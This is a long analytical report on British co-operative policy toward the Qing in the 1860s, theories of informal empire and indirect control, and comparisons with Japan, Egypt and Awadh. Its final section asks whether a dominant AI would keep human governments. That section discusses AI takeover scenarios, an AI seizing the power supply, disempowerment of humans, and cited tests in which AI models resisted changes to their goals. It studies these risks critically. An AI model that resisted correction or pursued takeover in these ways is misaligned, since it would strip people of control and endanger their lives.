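Bruce's alternative to gunboats, which Burlingame also promoted, became known as the co-operative policy. The four powers' envoys would consult one another and take their complaints to Beijing instead of threatening local officials. In return, they expected the Qing government to keep the treaties and make its officials do the same. Bruce told Russell in January 1863 that the Qing had to see that fair dealing would end "irregular and violent proceedings". He also rejected the idea that China was "a moral monster" that would break its word whatever Britain did.

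The policy also required the powers to restrain their own people. In July 1862 foreigners in Shanghai proposed making it a free city under the protection of the treaty powers, which would have taken the port and its revenue away from the Qing. The envoys did not support the idea, and Shanghai remained Chinese territory. In September Bruce sent British consuls a circular urging them to be more moderate.

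The Qing soon learned to use Western rules for their own purposes. In 1864 the Zongli Yamen helped publish a Chinese translation of Henry Wheaton's *Elements of International Law*, a standard American work. That spring a Prussian warship seized three Danish merchant ships off the north China coast because Prussia and Denmark were at war in Europe. The Zongli Yamen argued that the seizure had taken place in Chinese waters, and the Prussians released the ships and paid compensation. Bruce had said that he would welcome a China that defended its rights more boldly, but this case did not require Britain to give anything up.

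### After Nanjing

At the end of 1864, *The Times* predicted that the Qing would become harder to manage. It explained that Beijing had so far been friendly because of its "need of counsel and assistance", which was now much weaker.

The prediction was only partly right. The central government continued to accept the treaties. It let foreign envoys live in Beijing, kept the foreign customs service and finished paying the indemnities. It still feared another war, and its income increasingly depended on foreign trade, so it had good reasons to keep the peace even without the rebellion. Provincial officials were less co-operative because they needed likin for their armies. They kept trying to tax foreign goods inland, even though the treaty limited such taxes to a single payment.

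The Qing resisted more when foreigners asked for reform. In 1865 and 1866 Hart and Wade each gave the Zongli Yamen a memorandum on the empire's weaknesses, and urged the government to reform its administration and adopt innovations such as railways and telegraphs. The court sent the proposals to leading provincial officials for comment. Most opposed the larger changes, and some suspected that the foreigners wanted railways so they could penetrate the interior. By 1870 China had no railway, and the young emperor had still not received a foreign envoy.

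A dispute at Yangzhou, north of the Yangzi, showed how quickly Britain could return to force. In August 1868 a crowd attacked a house occupied by British missionaries. Medhurst, still consul at Shanghai, took warships to Nanjing, where Zeng was governor-general, and the navy held one of Zeng's steamers until he agreed to the British demands. Lord Clarendon, again foreign secretary, objected that the British should have sought redress through Beijing. But Medhurst had got a result by pressing the official who had authority over Yangzhou, and a protest in Beijing might not have succeeded.

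Gregory judges the intervention a failure in everything beyond defeating the Taiping, because it preserved "a reactionary and fundamentally hostile government" and British treaty rights still depended on gunboats. This verdict is fair if the intervention is judged by what Bruce hoped to achieve, but too harsh if it is judged by what Britain wanted from the treaties. British trade continued under a fixed tariff and Britain received the indemnity, both without having to govern China. Hendershot calls the relationship an example of "informal" imperialism that suited Britain's interest in free trade. The term fits the treaties, which Britain had imposed by force and the Qing could not safely cancel. But it exaggerates Britain's influence if it suggests that the Qing took instructions on their army, their officials or their plans for reform.

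Britain also weakened the co-operative policy. In 1869 Rutherford Alcock, by then the British minister in Beijing, signed a revised treaty that would have given the Qing higher duties on opium and silk and the right to keep a consul in Hong Kong. The agreement was unusually balanced, and the Qing had negotiated it peacefully through the channels Britain had told them to use. British merchants campaigned against it, and in 1870 their government refused to ratify it. In June of that year a crowd in Tianjin killed about twenty foreigners, including the French consul and ten nuns, and foreign warships gathered off the coast again.

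## When does a stronger power rule through an existing government?

In the nineteenth century, Britain often took what it wanted by treaty and left the governing to local officials, as it did when it kept the Qing in power. Yet it annexed a great deal of territory elsewhere in the same decades. Historians usually explain the difference by what Britain wanted and whether a local government could supply it. Two economists have since analysed how a stronger power can get a local ruler to do its work when it cannot see how hard he is trying.

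### Informal empire

Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, argued that historians who studied only Britain's colonies were judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Between 1841 and 1851, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places, although earlier writers had described mid-Victorian Britain as indifferent to empire because free trade seemed to make colonies unnecessary. Britain also built up nearly £1.2 billion of credit abroad between 1815 and 1880, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire.

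In "The Imperialism of Free Trade", John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that British industry kept drawing new regions into its trade, and that Britain used political power where a region was too insecure for trade and too weak to resist. Once a suitable government was in place, Britain could relax its control. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". The choice between informal control and rule depended on a territory's economic value, the strength of its political structure and its rulers' willingness to co-operate. It also depended on whether the society could change economically without outside control, what politics at home and abroad allowed, and how much freedom rival European powers left Britain.

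Most of these conditions favoured informal control in China. British sales there were too small to pay for an occupation, the Qing still had officials in most provinces, and Prince Gong was willing to work with the treaties. Parliament would accept only a small war, and Bruce feared that a larger British role would encourage Russia and France. Economic change was the condition the Qing met least well. Gallagher and Robinson count China as a partial failure because British political influence there brought in few new customers.

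They also write that London saw China's weakness as "an embarrassment, and not as a lever for extracting further concessions". They support this only with Lord Clarendon's remark in 1870 that British interests in China were strictly commercial, which is weak evidence of what ministers thought in 1862. Bruce's letters, however, do support the claim.

The treaties also gave Britain less reason to annex territory, because their most-favored-nation clause entitled it to any privilege the Qing granted another nation. Hendershot quotes the view that an ideal free-trade treaty would need only this clause. If Britain automatically received any privilege a rival won, ruling China would have added little to British trade.

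The economic historian D. C. M. Platt objected in 1968 that mid-Victorian ministers had a much narrower idea of what the government owed to traders. The evidence from China is mixed. Bruce sided with the Qing against British merchants over the Yangzi trade, but Britain had fought two wars to get the treaties those merchants used.

More seriously, the theory's summary of British policy fits almost any outcome. Historians can use it to explain any annexation as a failure of informal control, and the absence of annexation as a sign that informal control was enough. The list of conditions helps, but it does not show how much each one matters. Attard writes in *Informal Empire* that the term "informal empire" has always been contentious, and that the central issue was whether imperial historians would accept a new concept of empire.

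The historian David Landes offered a simpler theory, restated in *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (online 2010), that imperialism is a response to differences in power. In his view, some people will always try to exploit such a difference and will always find reasons for doing so. This helps explain why Britain could force treaties on China, but not why the allies left Beijing in 1860, when the difference in power was most obvious. Explaining their departure also requires considering the disadvantages of staying.

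### The bargain with local rulers

Robinson later decided that he and Gallagher had paid too little attention to Asians and Africans. In his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", he argued that European powers could defeat most Asian and African governments but could not afford to replace them. The Europeans needed local people to keep order, collect revenue and protect trade. He called this collaboration, and thought its terms largely determined the form of European control.

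In Robinson's account, a collaborating ruler has to keep two bargains at once, giving the foreigners enough to keep their support while holding the loyalty or obedience of his own society. The foreigners may use force against him if he concedes too little, but if he concedes too much, his subjects may stop obeying him, and then he is no use to the foreigners either. When a foreign power runs out of rulers who can keep both bargains, it has to govern the place itself or leave.

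This fits Prince Gong, who had to satisfy the envoys in Beijing without appearing to betray the empire. His rejection of the Lay-Osborn flotilla shows the limit set by the second bargain, since no Qing government could easily explain to its governors why a foreign captain need not obey them. The rebellion had made the first bargain more valuable to the Qing, so the powers lost some leverage once the rebellion was defeated in 1864.

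Part of Robinson's theory is close to a truism, since no foreign power could have governed hundreds of millions of people without local help. "Collaboration" is also a misleading word for some of what happened in China, because it suggests that the foreigners were in charge and the Chinese served them. Wu Xu and Yang Fang hired Ward for their own purposes, and Li Hongzhang used Gordon's guns to win a province that he went on to govern himself. The theory is more useful for explaining why a bargain breaks down than for predicting whether a stronger power will seek one.

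### Hidden effort and the threat of force

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) is the fullest formal treatment. It models a government that relies on a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. In China, the disturbance could be an attack on foreigners or an illegal tax on their goods.

In each period, the stronger power either intervenes or leaves the local ruler to control disturbances. If left in charge, the ruler decides whether to make an effort, which is a burden to him. The stronger power sees how bad the disturbance is but not whether he tried. Effort makes large disturbances less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a large disturbance could come from neglect or bad luck.

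The model assumes that a ruler will keep order better than the stronger power could if he tries, and worse if he doesn't. It also assumes that he would rather make the effort than suffer an intervention. If the two sides dealt with each other only once, he would have no reason to try. The stronger power would expect this and keep order itself, which is called direct control in the model.

Repeated dealings allow a better arrangement. The stronger power stays out while disturbances are small and punishes the ruler when one passes a certain size. He will make the effort if the punishment he expects to avoid is worth at least as much as the effort costs. At the point where the threat is just strong enough:

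**β × D × (C − P) = E**

Here E is what he gives up by making an effort, and D is how much that effort raises his chance of avoiding punishment. C is the value to him of being in a period of co-operation, P is the value of being in a period of punishment, and β is the weight he gives to the next period. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1, β is 0.9 and D is 0.3, or 30 percentage points. He will then make the effort only if C exceeds P by at least about 3.7.

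In this equilibrium the ruler makes the effort, so the stronger power punishes him only for bad luck. It must still punish him, because otherwise he would have no reason to try the next time.

Intervention also hurts the stronger power, which cannot commit in advance to future punishments. In the model, it can use more force than it needs to stop the immediate trouble. The extra force hurts both sides and is worth using only if the stronger power expects the ruler to co-operate afterwards. A harsher intervention therefore has to be shorter. If the stronger power could commit in advance, it would threaten to intervene permanently, and this stronger threat would let it intervene less often.

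Padró i Miquel and Yared also work out how changes in costs affect the best policy:

- If disturbances cost the stronger power more, or force costs it less, it should intervene more harshly but less often.
- If effort costs the local ruler more, the stronger power should intervene more harshly and more often, but for less time.

Early imperial Rome, for example, controlled its long frontiers through client kings and tribes, and for most of the period it kept fewer than 30 legions. In AD 9, a German force led by Arminius, a nobleman with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. Rome fought a brutal campaign in response from AD 14 to 16, then went back to managing the tribes from across the Rhine. It later made a nephew of Arminius king of their tribe.

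The war of 1856–60 fits the pattern of ruling through an existing government quite well, since the allies burned the Summer Palace and then left Beijing to the dynasty. The burning showed the court how the allies might punish another breach of the treaty, though it did not directly help enforce it. Palmerston's idea of "a Dressing every eight or ten years" is a crude version of the same policy. The Maritime Customs records also made it easier to see how much effort the court was making to comply.

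The model also helps explain why Bruce's threat in 1862 to defend only the foreign settlements was weak. Carrying it out would have hurt Britain too much for Prince Gong to believe it.

But the intervention against the Taiping helped a local government that might have fallen, rather than punishing it. Rulers in the model can put in less effort, but they cannot lose a civil war. The model also has only one local ruler, while Britain had to deal with both a court in Beijing and provincial governors who could ignore the court, so it was often unclear whose effort had failed.

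In an extension of their model, Padró i Miquel and Yared let the stronger power replace the ruler at a fixed cost. If that cost is below a certain level, the stronger power punishes the ruler only by replacement; otherwise it uses only intervention. This assumes the new ruler is identical to the old one, but British officials rejected the Taiping because they thought the rebels much less able to govern. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that their model cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends, which is much of what needs explaining about China in 1860 and 1862.

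Other recent research covers some factors the model omits. In 2011 John Gerring and colleagues argued that a stronger power is more likely to rule indirectly where the territory already has well-developed political institutions. China, with its long-established bureaucracy, fits this pattern. Alexander Downes, in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), found that governments installed by foreign powers face a higher risk of civil war. The new leaders must please both their foreign patron and their own people, who often want different things. Robinson's collaborators had the same difficulty, and an emperor chosen by the allies in 1860 would probably have had it too.

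### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not estimates for China, to show how the choice works. Suppose a stronger power gains 10 from a country whose government does everything the power wants. The value of working through a local government is 10 times the chance that the government can govern, times its degree of compliance, minus the cost of supporting or accepting it. The value of direct rule is 10 minus the costs of administering the country and overcoming resistance.

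| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support the old ruler | 0.8 (survival) × 0.6 (compliance) × 10 − 1 (aid) | 3.8 |
| Rule directly | 10 − 5 (administration) − 3 (resistance) | 2 |
| Accept the rebels | 0.4 (chance of governing) × 0.7 (compliance) × 10 − 2 (cost of the change) | 0.8 |

The old ruler is the best choice here, although the rebels would comply more fully if they could govern. If their chance of governing rose from 0.4 to 0.9, accepting them would be worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 4.3, making them the better choice. The two options are equal when that chance is about 0.83. Meadows and Bruce disagreed mainly about how likely the rebels were to be able to govern, and Bruce relied partly on Harvey's biased reports from Ningbo.

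Direct rule becomes the best choice if the combined losses from administration and resistance fall from 8 to below 6.2. If each reduces its value by only 1, direct rule is worth 8, more than twice the value of supporting the old ruler. A stronger power that could govern with almost no such losses would therefore have little reason to keep a local ruler who only partly complied, unless it valued his government for some other reason.

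The example can also be used to judge whether the aid was worthwhile. Without aid, supporting the old ruler would be worth 6 multiplied by his chance of surviving alone. Aid that costs 1 is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.63. If Gregory is right that the Taiping already faced "almost certain defeat" when Britain intervened, the aid probably cost more than it was worth by this calculation. But the example leaves out the danger to Shanghai during the war, which was Britain's most immediate reason for fighting.

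### Japan, Egypt and Awadh

In 1858, Japan's shogunate, a military government that ruled in the emperor's name, signed treaties with Britain and other powers. Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains in the southwest, led much of the opposition to the shogunate. British ships bombarded Satsuma's chief town, Kagoshima, in 1863, and joined French, Dutch and American ships in attacking Chōshū's guns at Shimonoseki in 1864. Both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners by force, and began to buy Western weapons and seek friendly relations with Britain.

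Harry Parkes, who had been Hope's interpreter at Nanjing, was the British minister in Japan when civil war broke out there in January 1868. The French minister, Léon Roches, had supported the shogunate, but Parkes and the other envoys declared neutrality. The new imperial government promised in February to honour the treaties, and Parkes recognised it that spring.

The shogunate had signed the treaties but did not receive the help that the Qing had, mainly because Britain could accept a victory by either side in Japan. Satsuma and Chōshū already had working governments of their own, which British officials thought the Taiping lacked. Neither side tried to capture Yokohama, the main port for foreign trade. In terms of the example, if both sides could govern and would comply at 0.6, neutrality was worth 6 whoever won, and helping one side would have reduced that to 5.

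Egypt shows how indirect control can break down. It formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, but its ruler, the Khedive, largely governed it himself. By the 1870s foreign loans had wrecked his finances, and Britain and France took control of them to protect investors and restore Egypt's credit. Gallagher and Robinson explain that this control provoked anti-European feeling and helped cause the 1881 revolt led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi. The Khedive's government could then no longer protect the investors or the Suez Canal, Britain's route to India.

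In 1882 Britain invaded Egypt to restore the Khedive and then leave. But it had damaged the government so badly that only British force could keep it working, and Britain became responsible for Egypt's defence, debts and development. Gladstone, the prime minister, said, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government." The Khedive kept his throne, but British officials controlled the important decisions. Elgin's instructions in 1860 had warned of the same danger in China.

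The historian A. G. Hopkins argued in 1986 that British officials exaggerated the disorder in Egypt before the invasion, and he gave more weight to Britain's financial interests as a cause. If he is right, Egypt is weaker evidence that Britain took control only when local government failed. It is still good evidence that an invasion meant to restore indirect control can make such control impossible.

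Awadh, a kingdom in northern India, is the hardest of these cases to explain with a theory that relies on compliance. In 1801 its ruler gave the East India Company about half his territory, accepted Company troops and agreed to follow British advice. His successors remained loyal and lent the Company large sums. In February 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed the kingdom, citing misgovernment. Its last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign away his government but told his people not to resist.

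Britain was partly responsible for the misgovernment, because the Company's protection gave the king less reason to fear his subjects if he governed badly. British officials disagreed about what to do. William Sleeman, who had represented the Company at Awadh's court, wanted it to take over the administration without annexing the kingdom or keeping its revenue. The Company annexed Awadh despite the king's compliance because direct rule looked cheap. British territory surrounded most of Awadh, the Company already had troops there, and it could use officials and methods from neighbouring provinces. Annexation also promised a large revenue.

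| Case | Could the existing government keep order? | Was there an acceptable rival? | How costly did direct rule look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1860–62 | In much of the country, with help | British officials thought not | Very costly |
| Japan, 1868 | Its control was failing | Yes, and it promised to keep the treaties | Costly |
| Egypt, 1882 | British ministers thought not | British ministers rejected Urabi | They expected a short occupation |
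| Awadh, 1856 | British officials thought it governed badly | Britain did not look for one | Cheap |

The expected cost of direct rule best explains why Britain annexed Awadh but not China. Britain stayed neutral in Japan because the shogunate had a rival that could govern and would honour the treaties. It occupied Egypt because the Khedive's government was weak, or Britain believed it was, and because the canal was important. Rulers' compliance does not explain these differences, since Britain annexed Awadh although its kings had complied the most, and helped the Qing although they had resisted the treaties more than the shogunate had.

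These four cases all involve Britain, so they cannot prove a general rule. In each, British officials acted on estimates that could be badly wrong. In Awadh they underestimated how damaging resistance would be. The kingdom became one of the main centres of the Indian rebellion of 1857, and many of the Company's rebel soldiers came from there. In 1858 the British government announced that it wanted no more territory in India and would respect the princes' rights. It then governed about two-fifths of the country through them.

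## Would a dominant AI keep human governments for similar reasons?

Britain left the Qing in power largely because governing China directly would have cost more than it was worth. The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Even if an AI system, or several acting together, became strong enough to defeat any human government, it would still need electricity, computer chips and people who did not sabotage their supply. Governments already keep order and get millions of people to obey the law. The AI might find it easier to get what it needed through these governments than to remove them.

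Several writers have argued for parts of this, and others think a dominant AI would have no use for people. This report infers the comparison with the Qing from the history of the war rather than taking it from any of these writers.

### Conquerors and local rulers

In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo discusses three European conquerors of the early 1500s: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. All three had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies, who help to win the next one. In the discussion after the talk, one participant said that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native.

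Kokotajlo meant this as a warning that an AI might take over without godlike technology. But in the same conquests, the small invading forces also kept parts of the governments they defeated. Another participant pointed out that the Spanish did not speak the local languages at first. They therefore worked through local elites and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Direct control came only much later.

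This supports only part of the argument. The Spanish kept local lords and tax systems but destroyed the Aztec and Inca monarchies, whereas Britain left the Qing emperor on his throne. Mexico and Peru also suggest that working through local rulers can be a step toward direct rule.

### Trading with a weaker party

Grace (2023) responds to the argument that AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, and estimates that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. She thinks people don't make this trade because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. AI systems can communicate with people, so even a very weak humanity might have something to offer, if only a promise not to interfere. Prince Gong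 similarly had something to offer in 1860. He could not defend Beijing, but he could still sign a treaty for a government with officials across China. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more formal case for trade. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. At present an AI system belongs to a company, which can switch it off or change its goals. A capable system with different goals from its owner's would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to stop it before it could. Salib and Goldstein describe this with invented payoffs:

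| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each. If neither had attacked, each would have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein doubt that the two sides could escape this by promising not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to exchange computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

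That calculation gives future exchanges the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but this holds only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so attacking is still worth more. Trade is worth more only if the figure is above 99.94 per cent. The argument therefore depends on that much patience, though an AI that traded every few seconds might well have it from one exchange to the next.

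Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think giving the AI legal rights would help by showing it that people meant to co-operate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. China fits this argument poorly, because Britain traded with the Qing for decades and still fought them twice, in large part to get better terms of trade.

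Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems of moderate power, which people cannot safely control but which would still lose something in a war and gain something from trade. For a much stronger system, they write, granting rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Britain in 1860 resembled the moderate system. It could capture Beijing but would have struggled to govern China, so the Qing case is weak evidence of what an AI that could govern easily would do.

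Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the stronger kind of AI, one smarter than people at everything. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, argues that such an AI would end life on Earth. On that view, it would have no governments left to work through.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect governments to last longer but think people could still lose control of them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people's work and co-operation. If AI replaced both, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI planned a takeover.

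### Officials, soldiers and local knowledge

Britain had few soldiers to spare for governing China and few officials who spoke Chinese, and training more officials would have taken years. An AI would not face this shortage in the same way, because it could copy itself and each copy would already have its skills. But every copy would need chips and electricity, and software cannot repair a power line without a machine or a person to do the work.

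The economy still runs largely on human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and that consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. An AI that removed people now would therefore disrupt much of the economy. These figures are a poor guide to how long that will remain true, because machines could take over many jobs before the long-run averages changed much.

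Salib and Goldstein think people are still far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects. Their example is folding laundry, but the reports they cite on laundry-folding robots date from 2022 and January 2024, which is old for this field. They themselves do not expect the advantage to last very long. Once robots can build and repair power stations, chip factories and other robots, an AI will lose its most obvious reason to keep a human workforce.

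AI systems also depend on people for direction. The companies that own them decide what to train them for, where to run them and when to shut them down, and the law backs those decisions. This control is imperfect. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals. A dominant AI would have escaped this control, so today's dependence is better evidence of how an AI might behave before it became dominant than of what it would do afterwards.

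Local knowledge would probably be less of a problem for an AI than it was for Bruce, who had to rely on reports like Harvey's from Ningbo. AI systems can already read many languages and vast amounts of what people have written about their own societies. An AI would know less about things nobody writes down, such as which officials take bribes or whose orders a village will follow. It might need human informants for that, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance much more extensive and accurate, which would reduce the need.

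### Obedience and revenue

An AI that abolished elected governments and gave orders itself might have to rely on force, as an emperor installed by the allies in 1860 probably would have. Kulveit and colleagues write that democracies depend on people obeying the law and paying their taxes largely voluntarily. As long as an AI needed such co-operation, it would have a good reason to keep parliaments, courts and familiar officials.

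This reason would last only as long as people could still make trouble. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what governments can do to their own people. Automated forces would weaken that limit.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts underestimate resistance, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements and demand new policies in anticipation of AI's effects, which could change or reverse AI's course before it becomes dominant. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it, and answer that companies made rich by AI would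 use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But most of the feedback they describe makes matters worse, while Jedlička expects some of it to counteract the slide.

Direct rule would take more resources if people resisted strongly, which could lead an AI to keep governments that people still obeyed. But strong resistance could also start a conflict in which each side has reason to strike first.

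The two cases differ most over taxes. Britain and France relied on the Qing to collect the money for their indemnities. An AI might have little need for a government to collect taxes for it, because it could earn money by working. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI does much of the work in an economy, taxes on AI will replace much of what governments now raise from people. The government would then depend on the AI for its income.

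They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to please their citizens. A government that relied on AI for most of its income would be easy for the AI to influence and cheap to keep. The AI could have this reason to leave governments in place for a long time, but citizens would have lost one of their main ways of influencing them.

### Rivals, aims and critics

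Britain limited what it did in China partly because it feared encouraging Russia and France. Several competing AI systems might restrain one another similarly, each preferring an independent human government to one controlled by another system. But each might also try to seize control before the others could. This restraint would disappear if one AI became strong enough to defeat all the others, so it cannot protect human governments from a dominant AI.

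Britain mainly wanted to trade with China, which didn't require governing it. Nobody knows what a dominant AI would want. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its own processing power for mathematics. If it were short of energy, it would be competing with people, who need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

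An optimist quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He expects most governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting its energy use. That is reasonable while governments can enforce such measures, but it would not work against an AI that could defeat them, because a government would need the AI's consent to protect people from it.

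Even limited aims can grow, as Britain's did in India.

Opposition in Parliament helped keep the war in China small, but a dominant AI would have no parliament to restrain it. Its makers might have trained it to care what people think, but then it would keep human governments because of its values, not because keeping them took fewer resources than replacing them.

The comparison works better for a country or company that controlled a dominant AI. Voters, shareholders, allies and employees might still object to conquest, and its leaders might want only something limited, such as trade or security. But if the AI could replace the employees and soldiers whose co-operation the leaders needed, some of these critics would lose their influence.

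### What one case can show

Anyone who uses the Qing to show that strong powers preserve weak governments has chosen the case knowing how it ended. Awadh would suggest the opposite, because its king complied with the British and still lost his kingdom.

The history is still useful because British officials' letters and despatches show why Britain acted as it did. An AI that faced similar costs might make a similar choice. But Britain's decision to keep the Qing is much weaker evidence that AI systems will *usually* keep governments.

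Studying more empires would help only up to a point. In every historical case the stronger side consisted of people, who were few compared with the population they wanted to control and who needed food, pay and time to learn. No empire could manufacture experienced officials. More cases of indirect control could teach us a lot about human conquerors, but they would not cover the most important difference here, which is that an AI might not have these limits.

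Direct evidence would be more useful, and some should emerge as firms and government offices soon have to decide whether to keep people in jobs that AI can do more cheaply. If they keep people mainly because customers and citizens trust them, then legitimacy may protect human institutions for some time. If they quickly remove people and keep only the job titles, Kulveit and colleagues' account becomes more convincing.

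### Trade may not protect the weaker side

People who hope an AI would keep trading with humans usually rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. A very capable AI might likewise leave some work to people because its computing time would be worth more on other tasks.

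*Comparative advantage and AI*, an online discussion, points out that the principle of comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone. One side might do even better by killing the other and taking what it owns. Participants disagreed about whether European settlers traded much with Native Americans. If they did, as one participant insisted, the example is worse for the optimists, because the trade did not stop the settlers from taking the land.

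Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares trading with a superintelligence for sunlight to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would refuse if he could buy the cookie for less from someone else, even if he valued it at more than $77. Similarly, an AI might need work that people can do but get it done using fewer resources with robots or copies of itself. This is also the main problem with applying the Qing case to a very capable AI, because Britain could not easily make a substitute for the Qing bureaucracy, but an AI might be able to build one.

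Part of Salib and Goldstein's reply is that war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 per cent on average, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. People could also make an attack worse for the AI, for example by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if it tried to take over. An AI that depended on those chips would have to take the threat seriously until it had a secure supply of its own.

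Salib and Goldstein also argue that a more capable AI could gain more from delegating work, because its own time would be worth more. But people would get that work only if they cost less than any machine the AI could use instead. They accept that the ease of copying AI systems could upset the incentives for peace, so they would not give these systems a right to reproduce without oversight. Such a law might keep a moderately capable system from becoming dominant, but it could not restrain one that already was.

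### Whose survival?

Even if an AI left human governments in place, many people could still die. A government needs people to govern, but it could survive the loss of a large part of its population. The Qing dynasty survived a war that killed at least twenty million people. A population can also survive the end of its government, as most people in Awadh did when their kingdom ended.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments might survive without serving their citizens. People could still vote, and politicians could still pass laws, but AI systems would advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out in ways few people understood. Kokotajlo has suggested a more violent route to a similar outcome, in which AI advisers help one human faction defeat the others and then become the real rulers. In both cases, a country might keep its constitution and ministers but lose the power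 to decide anything important. The Qing kept much more power than that, as their rejection of Lay's terms for the flotilla showed.

People could also survive but be poor. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage alone does not guarantee that everyone will have a job or that wages will be enough to live on.

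A peaceful bargain might not leave people with much either. If the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, the AI could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and people about 1 per cent. Both sides would still prefer peace, but only on terms that left people with between 1 and 2 per cent of all resources.

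That might be enough for a comfortable life if AI had made the world much richer. Salib and Goldstein think trade with AI could make people immensely wealthy, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for a time while their share of economic power shrank. But people with such a small share would have little say in what happened next, and the AI could demand better terms as it grew stronger.
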